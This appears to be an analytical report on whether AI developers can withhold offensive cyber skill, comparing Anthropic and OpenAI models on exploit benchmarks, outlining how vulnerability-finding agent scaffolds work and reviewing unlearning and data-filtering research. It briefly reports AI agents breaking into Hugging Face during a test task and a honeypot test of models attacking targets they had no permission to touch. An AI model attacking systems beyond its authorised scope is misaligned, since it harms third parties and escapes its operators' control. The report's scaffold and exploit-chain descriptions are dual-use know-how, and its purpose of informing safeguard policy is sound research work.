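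The two largest increases may overstate the change. One is Opus 5's rise from 8.8% to 52.4% on the Firefox test, much of which could come from a better success rate on the two easiest bugs. Choosing which crash to work on is part of the task, so a model that spots an easy bug can use it again and again, and the percentages mostly measure how reliably it does that. The web page *Firefox 147*, which summarises Anthropic's earlier results for Mythos Preview, also gives scores with the two easiest bugs removed, and Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits falls from about 72% to 4.4%. Anthropic's account of the Opus 5 result doesn't include scores without those bugs.

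The other reason is that the flaws in the Firefox and V8 tests are public, along with their fixes. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so the model may have read discussions of some of them. On tests where such reading would help less, Opus 5 still improved clearly at exploitation without cyber training, but by much less than fiftyfold. It succeeded 33.7% of the time on the private CyScenarioBench scenarios, up from 24.4%. On OSS-Fuzz, where the software is fully patched, it reached 0.8 or higher on ten targets, while Opus 4.8 reached at most 0.6, on one target.

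### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute found even less of a gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, simulated networks of the kind it had used to test Mythos Preview. Anthropic reprints the findings in the system card.

| Range | What it simulates | Opus 5 | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network | Finished 8 of 10 attempts | AISI calls the results comparable |
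| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus on every machine | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each reached step 21 at best, but completed more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Captured 3 of 5 flags on its best attempts | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 finished none |

AISI concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they are inside. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

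The most likely reason Opus 5 keeps up here but falls behind on exploits is that the ranges test a different skill. AISI fills them with weaknesses that are common in real organisations: outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these, link them together and keep track of a long operation, but doesn't have to write a new browser exploit. That is fairly close to what a system administrator does, and a model gets better at it through general training on long tasks with tools.

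Leaving cyber tasks out of training might make a public model less able to help with the rare attack on a well-defended target, while it still gets good at ordinary break-ins. Those are probably the bigger worry for a small business or a local hospital with old software.

As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody defends these networks or acts on the alarms. CyScenarioBench has monitoring that does respond, and it is also the multi-stage test on which Opus 5 was clearly behind Mythos 5. The monitoring may explain the gap, although nine scenarios are too few to be confident. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and thinks larger budgets would improve the results, so its figures may be too low for all the models.

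*Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (BB Arena, 2026) reports a newer outside test made up of 100 private web application exercises. The model gets no source code or hints and has to prove four successive stages of an attack. Opus 5 came first among 31 configurations in the November update, with 22 exercises solved, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21. The list of top models includes no Mythos model, so it doesn't show how large the gap to the restricted line is, but it does show that Opus 5 isn't weak at attacks compared with other general models. BB Arena sells security exercises for training AI. Its test scores a refusal the same as a failure, so some of the models below Opus 5 may be more capable than their scores suggest.

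### Was the missing training the cause?

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their practice tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of leaving security tasks out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, agrees that avoiding cyber training is part of why Opus 5 can't string exploits together as Mythos 5 can, but suspects that model size is key too. He reasons that a bigger model improves most on the hardest and most complex tasks, and only a little on everyday ones. That fits the results quite well, since Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trails it at finishing exploits. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. This suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, but prices depend on other things too.

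The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, which the company doesn't say when it compares the two models. Its clearest statement about the restricted line is that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for this skill. If the same was true of Mythos 5, neither model had cyber training, so leaving it out can't explain the difference between them. If Mythos 5 did have cyber training, Anthropic either changed its approach after Mythos Preview or was using "explicitly" in a narrow sense.

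Anthropic states that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no targeted cyber training. It does not say this about Mythos 5.1 in the introduction to that model's cyber chapter or in the section on how it was trained. The omission is a small hint that Mythos 5.1 did have such training, since the company would probably repeat a reassuring fact if it still applied, but it does not prove it.

If Mythos 5 practised on cyber tasks and was otherwise at least as good a model as Opus 5, the gap between their scores is the most that practice could have added, and model size explains part of it. On ExploitBench the gap is 33 runs out of 410, while Opus 5 gained 97 runs over Opus 4.8 from general training alone, so leaving cyber tasks out made less difference than eight weeks of ordinary progress. On CyScenarioBench the gap is larger than the gain, at 13 points compared with 9.

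The assumption could be wrong. Opus 5 is newer than Mythos 5 and beats it on some general tests, so security training may be making up for weaknesses elsewhere in Mythos 5. In that case, the training could add more skill than the gap between the two models suggests. Without a version of Opus 5 that had the extra training to compare against, the effect of leaving it out could be anywhere from nothing to large.

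None of this helps much in choosing between the two accounts of where Mythos Preview's skill came from. The steep rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 fits Anthropic's account, that general progress produced the skill, while the lag behind Mythos 5 fits Beren Millidge's, that practice on attacks produced it.

### After Opus 5

In September the restricted line moved further ahead on exploits, and then the Opus line caught up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, more than twice as many as Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also exploited Firefox in 98% of attempts and reached the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, but its rate of finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz didn't improve.

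Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation the company reports. In July the public Opus model was well behind the best restricted model at exploitation, but 60 days later its successor matched a stronger restricted model. Mowshowitz had predicted something like this in his review of Opus 5, writing that staying Opus-sized and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long".

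Size doesn't seem to explain Opus 5.5's scores. The model costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 and produces its output more than 30% faster, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. A much larger model would more likely be slower and more expensive. So Opus 5.5 is probably no larger than Opus 5, yet it reaches the level of Mythos 5.1, which Opus 5 didn't.

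The remaining explanation is training. Perhaps general improvement was enough, in which case leaving out cyber tasks delays exploit skill by a few months at most and is now of little use. Or perhaps Anthropic stopped leaving them out, in which case the method may have been working when the company gave it up, perhaps because it thought its filters would be enough. Anthropic stated in the executive summary for Opus 5 that it hadn't specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, but the summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't include that statement.

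Whichever is true, Anthropic treats Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differently. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5 looser limits because it was worse at exploiting flaws, and expected its filters to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5.5 came with the protections of Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the change reached the cheaper Sonnet line six days later, when Sonnet 5.5 became the first Sonnet to ship with cyber limits that Anthropic had kept for its top models. Sonnet 5 had needed only the lighter safeguards of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

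So the practical benefit of a weaker model, fewer blocks for ordinary programmers, lasted for one release. Leaving cyber tasks out doesn't seem to have harmed Opus 5's coding much, since it matched or beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many general evaluations at half of Fable 5's price. A developer that can get two months of looser filters with almost no harm to the product might reasonably take them, as long as it has the stricter filters ready for the next model.

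By then the best exploit skill was already in another model. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains that an internal research model had built, including taking over a computer through Chrome after one click by the user, bypassing the Android lock screen, and taking over a Linux machine with no user action. Anthropic hasn't released that model to anyone, so for now it is withholding the skill by keeping the whole model in-house.

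## How much do specialised models and agents add?

Anthropic tried to leave security practice out of a general model, whereas OpenAI trains copies of its general models further on security work for vetted customers. Comparing a copy with the original shows roughly how much the extra training adds. OpenAI's specialised models seem to have added less than the step from one general model to the next. If the extra training supplied most of the danger, a developer could sell the general model freely and hold back only the specialised copy and any scaffold it had built for security work.

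### More skill, or fewer refusals?

A specialised model can outscore a general one because it is better at the task or because it refuses less often. OpenAI's launch of GPT‑6 Cyber included RemoteExploitBench, a test whose targets are business systems such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, so the test probably has about 20. GPT‑6 Astra, the general model OpenAI made it from, refused every task, even with the looser Daybreak Blue access, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports. The result therefore doesn't show whether Astra could do the tasks.

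OpenAI released four cyber-specialised models in 2026, and they differ in how much skill they add. It presented GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, released in April, mainly as a version of GPT‑5.4 that refused less security work, including reverse engineering of compiled programs.

According to the website Tokenfeed, OpenAI said that the May preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was also no smarter than GPT‑5.5, just less likely to refuse. The standard GPT‑5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a known flaw. A middle tier wrote and documented the exploit. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also ran the attack, took over a test server and reported back.

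The full version followed in June, and this time OpenAI published higher scores, listed in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The largest gain was on ExploitGym, from 25.95% to 39.5%. Some of that gain may still come from greater willingness to comply, because ExploitGym requires working attacks, and GPT‑5.5 was most likely to refuse requests for those. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, the gain was under four points.

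### GPT‑5.6‑Cyber won some tests and lost others

The August model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, is the most informative of the earlier three because OpenAI published the tests where it did worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol as well as those where it did better.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was much more willing than Sol to carry out advanced security requests. In OpenAI's test, it completed 95.0% of them, compared with 57.3% for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and hardly any for Sol. Sol, with and without its filters, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber both refused a request for a macOS tool that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's password prompts. Axios described GPT‑5.6‑Cyber as a "more cyber-permissive version" of Sol, though OpenAI had also trained it to do the work better.

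The gains in skill were patchy:

- On ExploitGym, it beat both Sol and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.
- It also beat Sol on a test that supplies the current release of an open-source project and asks for the most damaging working demonstration the model can produce, with a write-up. The score depends partly on how accurately the model judges the severity of what it found.
- It lost to Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI thinks this was because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.
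- It lost to Sol on ExploitBench, which OpenAI considers harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser engine's defences stay on and the model learns less about the flaw. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol did best and used fewer tokens. With 600 turns the gap narrowed.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber also tends to reason at greater length than Sol, using more tokens, so some of its wins may have come from extra computing. On these results, the security training shifted skill towards particular tasks rather than raising it on all of them. Consistent with this, OpenAI rated both models "high" for cyber capability and judged that the improvements on the tasks it had trained for were too small to make GPT‑5.6‑Cyber "critical".

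OpenAI also reports that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber discovered two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that can be chained together. The first was in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, which wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. A program that used that number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The second flaw let the attack escape V8's internal sandbox. The model also found more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of these flaws Sol would have found with the same time and money, so the finds are evidence of what the newest models can do but hardly any evidence about what specialisation adds.

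### GPT‑6 Cyber against GPT‑6 Astra

GPT‑6 Cyber has the best-documented advantage. All the scores below are OpenAI's own.

| Test | General model | Specialised model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, June | GPT‑5.5: 25.95% | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber: 39.5% | 13.6 points |
| CyberGym | GPT‑5.5: 81.8% | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT‑5.5: 63.1% | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 points |
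| ExploitGym, November | GPT‑6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT‑6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 points |
| Web penetration testing | GPT‑6 Astra: 32% | GPT‑6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 points |

The June and November ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI built a new version of the test in a more isolated environment in between. In the web test, the model attacks a site from outside, without seeing its source code, and its score is the share of the site's flaws it finds (recall).

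GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym in the November comparison. Astra, a model for the general public, scored 10.3 points higher, and the security training added another 6.1. So without its refusals, Astra would have been better at writing exploits than the specialised model that OpenAI had been restricting access to since August.

GPT‑6 Cyber is probably better than Astra at security tasks. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that GPT‑6 Cyber did better on most of them, even when OpenAI counted only those that Astra attempted. However, Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that an outside tester found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT‑6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The tester was Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, which is listed as a tester in the GPT‑6 Cyber system card. Riley also reports that neither model got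 past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

Irregular had also measured the difference between the general models, Sol and Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that a tester can verify, with no planted flaw or set route. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Irregular worked with OpenAI on this evaluation, so it isn't fully independent, but Irregular presumably had the same relationship with OpenAI when it compared Astra with GPT‑6 Cyber and found the two models similar. Between Sol and Astra, it found the largest improvement on its hardest suite.

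The exception for long tasks matters because attacks on well-defended systems usually fail at the long tasks. The exception also fits the August result on ExploitBench, where GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did relatively better when it had twice as many turns. Security training may mostly help a model keep going without losing track of a complicated attack. If so, withholding the specialised model would make little difference to a thief looking for an unpatched server but more to a team trying to break into a hardened one.

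OpenAI also used some of the training to teach the model restraint. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task in a test environment. OpenAI then built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with easy targets that it has no permission to attack. Without any safety instructions, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber attacked one of them in 5.51% of runs and GPT‑6 Cyber in 0.07%. That improvement makes the model safer for its owner but no less useful to someone who steals it, who can list the victim's systems as permitted targets.

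General models kept improving after GPT‑6 Cyber came out. Twelve days later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers new versions of the general models Astra and Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI calling them "the most capable models we've released for cybersecurity tasks". Taken literally, this means a general model had overtaken the specialised one in less than two weeks. But OpenAI may have meant only models on general release, and a direct comparison would be better evidence than the wording of a summary.

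General models can also carry out a whole attack without security-specific training beyond what their developer gives every version. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no planted weaknesses, and its designers had reviewed its security as a careful company would. The institute reports that both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also rates the general model, Astra, "critical", the same rating as GPT‑6 Cyber.

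### 948 exploits against 166

One result from the launch seems to contradict this. OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. With GPT‑5.6 Sol and the same testing system, they had done so for 166. That is a 5.7-fold increase, but it is not necessarily due to specialisation.

But the 948-to-166 figure combines the effects of specialisation and a newer generation of model. Sol is a general model from July, while GPT‑6 Cyber is its successor, Astra, with further security training. Comparing GPT‑6 Cyber with Astra on the same kernel would isolate the effect of specialisation, and comparing Astra with Sol would do the same for the new generation.

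Irregular's results give a rough idea of how much the model generation alone could explain. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. If the same ratio held for Linux, Astra would have exploited about 420 flaws. The other 528 would then be due to specialisation, requests that Astra would have refused, or a larger budget. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio on a different test, so Astra's true number could be much higher or lower.

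The count is also weaker evidence about break-ins than it seems. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, explains that the Linux exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it, so an attacker needs some other way to get that account. Still, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and experts have been checking Linux for decades.

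The 81 high-severity flaws that GPT‑6 Cyber found in Firefox have a similar problem as evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says it had already hardened the browser with several generations of AI models, so the new model found flaws that older ones had missed. But Astra might have found many of them too.

### How a vulnerability-finding agent works

The other candidate for the dangerous part is the scaffold. A model that can recognise a flaw when it sees one still needs something to decide where to look and what to do with each suspicion. Most vulnerability-finding agents work in four stages:

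1. **Candidate search.** The scaffold divides the program into pieces that a model can read and ranks them, for instance by whether they handle data from strangers. It may also start with warnings from older scanning tools, or with a recent bug fix, since programmers often make the same mistake in several places.
2. **Testing.** For each suspicion, the model writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it inside an isolated machine. A memory checker reports whether the program did anything illegal.
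3. **Triage.** A fresh copy of the model removes duplicates, checks whether an outsider's data can reach the faulty code, and estimates how serious the flaw is.
4. **Patching.** The model writes a fix, rebuilds the program, and confirms that the input no longer works and that the program's normal tests still pass.

According to SQ Magazine, OpenAI describes almost the same steps for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, ending with the model preparing evidence for a human to review. An attacker could keep the first three steps and replace patching with exploit development.

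The scaffold is useful mainly because it lets a model make many attempts and discard the failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of spotting a certain flaw each time it reads the code. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 1,000 attempts success is almost certain. This only works if the testing stage can pick out the ten or so good answers from about 990 bad ones. Memory flaws suit these agents well because they can cause crashes, which are easy to detect, whereas a mistake in a login system's logic usually doesn't crash anything. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws.

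### Two agents that used general models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public contest for such agents, the AI Cyber Challenge. It planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and patch them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won.

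The teams relied mainly on general commercial models and combined them with fuzzers and other established tools. Those models were far weaker than Astra, so a good scaffold adds something. The contest was easier than a real search in one way, because DARPA supplied programs already set up for automated testing. The finalists had agreed to publish their systems afterwards, and four of the seven did so that same day. This is the more important fact for a developer thinking about holding back its security agent, because anybody can download one of those systems and connect a newer model to it.

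Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero security team and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, searches real software for flaws using a code browser, a debugger and a place to run scripts. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a small database in nearly every phone and browser, before the faulty code reached an official release. It was using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model on general sale. Google helped by starting the agent from recent changes to SQLite, and it looked for related mistakes that those changes had left behind. In 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about, after the company's threat analysts had picked up signs of it. A few weeks later Google listed 20 more flaws the agent had found, in programs that included FFmpeg.

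Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that Aardvark, an early OpenAI agent that scanned code, identified flaws and proposed patches, was in private beta in December 2025 and had found new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Keeping Aardvark private withheld a convenient tool, but DARPA's finalists had already published the method four months earlier.

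### Small models and the relevant code

If most of Mythos Preview's success came from its scaffold, a small, cheap model in a good scaffold should be able to match it. AISLE came close to showing this when the small open models it tested recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but AISLE had given them the code that contained the flaws.

Giving a model only the flawed code removes the hard part of the task, which is telling that code apart from the rest of the program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. If it is given only the flawed function, it looks excellent. If it has to read the whole program, it also raises about 500 false alarms, and someone has to check them all. A test that uses only flawed code measures the 90% detection rate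 but not the 5% false alarm rate, which matters much more in practice.

AISLE's side can fairly reply that Anthropic's scaffold also directed the model to some extent, because it ranked the files and gave each copy of Mythos Preview one to start from. The testing stage can also remove many false alarms without extra work, since a suspicion that never produces a crash can be dropped. Shao writes that Google similarly used to promote a light, low-cost model that could scan large codebases repeatedly, although it has since started giving vetted defenders its most capable general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails.

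So small models could probably find a good share of the memory flaws in neglected software, if somebody spends enough on attempts and checking. They are less likely to replace Mythos Preview where findings can't be checked automatically or where the flaw must be turned into an exploit. On ExploitBench, a proprietary scaffold raised one rival model's score above zero, but the score remained far below Mythos Preview's.

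### What a restriction would withhold

Withholding GPT‑6 Cyber denies the public a model that refuses fewer requests more than it denies them skill. By OpenAI's figures, Astra's ExploitGym score is 87% of GPT‑6 Cyber's, and its recall on the web test is 79% of GPT‑6 Cyber's. Astra's refusals and filters stop the public from using that skill, so the restriction on GPT‑6 Cyber is only as effective as those safeguards. For someone who gets past them, GPT‑6 Cyber would add little except on long, difficult attacks.

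That is still a reason to restrict it. A model that agrees to 95% of advanced attack requests would save criminals the trouble of getting round Astra's safeguards, and ordinary programmers lose nothing without it. But the restriction can't be the main protection. In its safety report on GPT‑5.6, OpenAI justified selling the previous generation widely by arguing that the general model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That argument didn't rest on the absence of a specialised model. OpenAI also warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink, and with Astra it probably has.

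Restricting a security agent withholds even less. Anthropic found the FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs with its ordinary coding agent, an isolated container and a one-paragraph prompt. A competent programmer could build a similar setup in a few days, probably with the model's help. The polished parts take longer, especially triage that maintainers can trust, but an attacker can tolerate more false alarms than open-source maintainers can. For most outsiders, the bigger obstacles are the money for thousands of attempts and access to a model strong enough to make them worthwhile. Of these, the developer controls only access to the model.

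## Can the skill be removed from a model?

Restricting a specialised model or an agent leaves most of the skill inside the general model. If a developer could remove it from that model too, someone who got past every refusal and filter would still get little help finding vulnerabilities. Researchers have come close to removing knowledge of parts of biology from small models. For hacking, they have mostly shown that they can make a model fail quiz questions. None of the experiments below tests whether a strong coding model can lose its skill at exploits and still write good code. Anthropic tried to reduce the skill in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, but disclosed very little about how.

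### Three points at which to act

Before training, a developer can filter out documents that teach the unwanted skill. During training, it can limit the skill, for example by penalising successful attacks, or by confining what the model learns from security text to a part of the network that can later be switched off. After training, it can make the model unlearn the skill through a short extra round of training that makes it perform badly on the subject.

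Filtering the training data is the most durable way to withhold the skill, but also the most expensive. A developer that filters and then wants a full-strength version for vetted users has to train a second model from scratch, which costs an enormous amount at the size of Claude or GPT. Unlearning is much cheaper, and the developer can keep the original model for trusted users. But unlearning starts from a model that already has the skill, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability as "extremely hard" to remove once a model has it.

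### How one unlearning method works

The best-known method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced together with a test of dangerous knowledge. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes the next a list of numbers called activations, which encode what the model has made of the text so far. RMU scrambles the activations for dangerous text and tries to leave all others alone:

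1. Collect two sets of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove and the retain set covers what the model should keep. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set is papers and documents on the dangerous subject, and the retain set is Wikipedia text.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. Choose a layer, a random direction *u* and a size *c*. Together they give a meaningless target, *c·u*.
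4. Run forget text through the model and measure how far its activations are from the target.
5. Run retain text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
6. Add the two distances, with a weight α on the second, and adjust the model's weights in a few layers to make the total smaller. Repeat.

```
loss = |h(forget) − c·u|²  +  α · |h(retain) − h_old(retain)|²
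```

Here *h* denotes the activations of the model being changed and *h_old* those of the frozen copy. The first term shrinks as the activations for every dangerous passage approach the same noise, which leaves the later layers no usable information about the passage. The second term is zero as long as harmless text produces the same activations as before.

The two terms conflict when dangerous and harmless text produce similar activations. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A passage on how attackers overflow a buffer produces (1.0, 3.0), a passage on why programmers should check lengths produces (1.1, 2.9), and the target is (6, 0). Training has to move the first activation by almost six units without moving the second, which is about a seventh of a unit away from it. If α is large, the model probably keeps the knowledge in both passages, and if α is small, it probably loses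 both. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which of them carry the dangerous knowledge.

The choice of retain set matters too. Wikipedia contains very little code, so with that retain set the formula does little to protect the model's ability to program.

### Failing a quiz about hacking

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from about 44% to 28%, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only about a point. But accuracy on MMLU's computer-security questions, which are close to the targeted subject, dropped much more than accuracy on its college computer science questions. Zephyr started only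 19 points above guessing, so it didn't have much of this knowledge to remove.

Later methods score better on the same test. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers turned the WMDP cyber material into question-and-answer pairs and trained a model to do badly on the offensive ones and well on general computing. They report a large drop in offensive performance and little change in general computing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower cyber scores than RMU's and slightly higher MMLU scores on two open models, of 8 and 34 billion parameters. More than two years after WMDP appeared, researchers were still comparing new methods with RMU by multiple-choice accuracy, on models much weaker than those that worry the developers.

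Some of what the test counts as dangerous is ordinary knowledge for administrators. *AGT^AO* (2026) gives the example of the LM hash, an old and easily cracked form in which Windows stored passwords. The researchers want the model to forget that Windows doesn't create an LM hash when the password is longer than 15 characters. After unlearning, their model politely declines to answer. This fact could help an attacker, but it would also help anyone setting a company's password rules.

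Quizzes also test recall, while finding a vulnerability is mostly reasoning about code. A model could forget every fact about Windows passwords and still notice that a parser never checks a length field against 64. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can read the weights RMU changes to see what was removed. Developers could therefore only find out whether unlearning had removed the skill by running something like ExploitBench before and after.

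Further training also tends to bring the knowledge back. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it is meant to forget. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it briefly on new examples, and 512 passages (about half a million tokens) reversed most of the unlearning.

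The risk that a little fine-tuning will restore the skill is greatest for models with published weights. If a company keeps its weights private, the skill could still be restored by someone who steals them, or by customers if the company lets them fine-tune the model. A skill that returns so easily was probably never removed, so a good jailbreak might also bring it out.

### Filtering does better in biology

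In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training. Safeguards that developers add after training have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of these attacks. The filtered models resisted substantially better, in attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

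Developers of biological models already rely on filtering pretraining data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

Filtering has drawbacks besides the second training run. Undesired passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also discards good data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens for this reason. The same paper notes evidence that a model trained on less data about a harmful subject can be harder to train to refuse requests about it.

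Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a way to get several filtered models from one training run. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it makes predictions using both its shared weights and the virology module. The module always learns from that text, but in their main experiment the shared weights learned from only about half of it, so virology knowledge collects in the module. The developer can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

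They measured what a model had lost by comparing it with an ordinary model at earlier stages of training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On a set of children's stories, switching off one topic brought its score to 0.61, and a separately trained model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Kept topics scored 0.95 on average. GRAM and filtering agreed similarly in an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, and the removed subjects resisted the half-million-token attack that had undone MaxEnt. Among models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger ones lost more of the removed subject.

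Roland and colleagues used about 1/600 as many tokens in their recovery test as *Deep Ignorance* did, and they expect a bigger attack to recover part of the skill even from filtered models. The larger problem here is that their cybersecurity module learned from about 40 million tokens of research papers on the subject, while ordinary code went into the shared weights. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers, but they didn't test whether the model could still find bugs.

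Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, and that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Why code is harder than biology

Most text about dangerous viruses is easy to recognise because it uses specialised vocabulary and appears largely in certain journals and databases. Programmers and accountants hardly ever need it. A protein database can be filtered by species name.

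Security knowledge has no such boundary, because ordinary records of software repairs are full of it. When a programmer fixes the parser from the earlier example, the project's public history stores the old version, the new one, and usually a note such as "reject names longer than 64 characters". Such fixes teach a model both how to repair code and what a vulnerable parser looks like, so filtering them out to remove the second lesson also removes examples of the first. Deleting only the fixes labelled as security problems wouldn't help much, since many programmers fix dangerous bugs without realising they are dangerous.

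Missing labels weaken filtering in general. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, close to a model trained on all the data. GRAM did much better, with a lower score of 0.60, probably because unlabelled text on a subject mostly updates the module that already specialises in it. This is the best reason to think a modular method might one day work for code, though the labelled share of bug fixes would presumably be far below half.

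A coding model can also work out much of what a filter removed. Within minutes, it can write a program with a missing check, send it bad input, watch it crash and try again. A biology model that has never read about a virus has no comparable way to experiment.

Studies of unlearning in code bear some of this out, though none of them targets hacking:

- *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tried existing methods on code that a developer might need to remove, and found that they left models practically unusable for writing programs. Its own method, PROD, is meant to avoid this by suppressing the unwanted code and preserving the rest of the model's predictions.
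- *UNBIND* (2026) reports cutting the reproduction of particular pieces of code by 97.3% to 99.1%. The model then solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and six fewer on another. But the method stops a model from repeating specific code it has memorised, which is a much narrower aim than removing a skill, and it works by steering the model as it runs, so the weights don't change.
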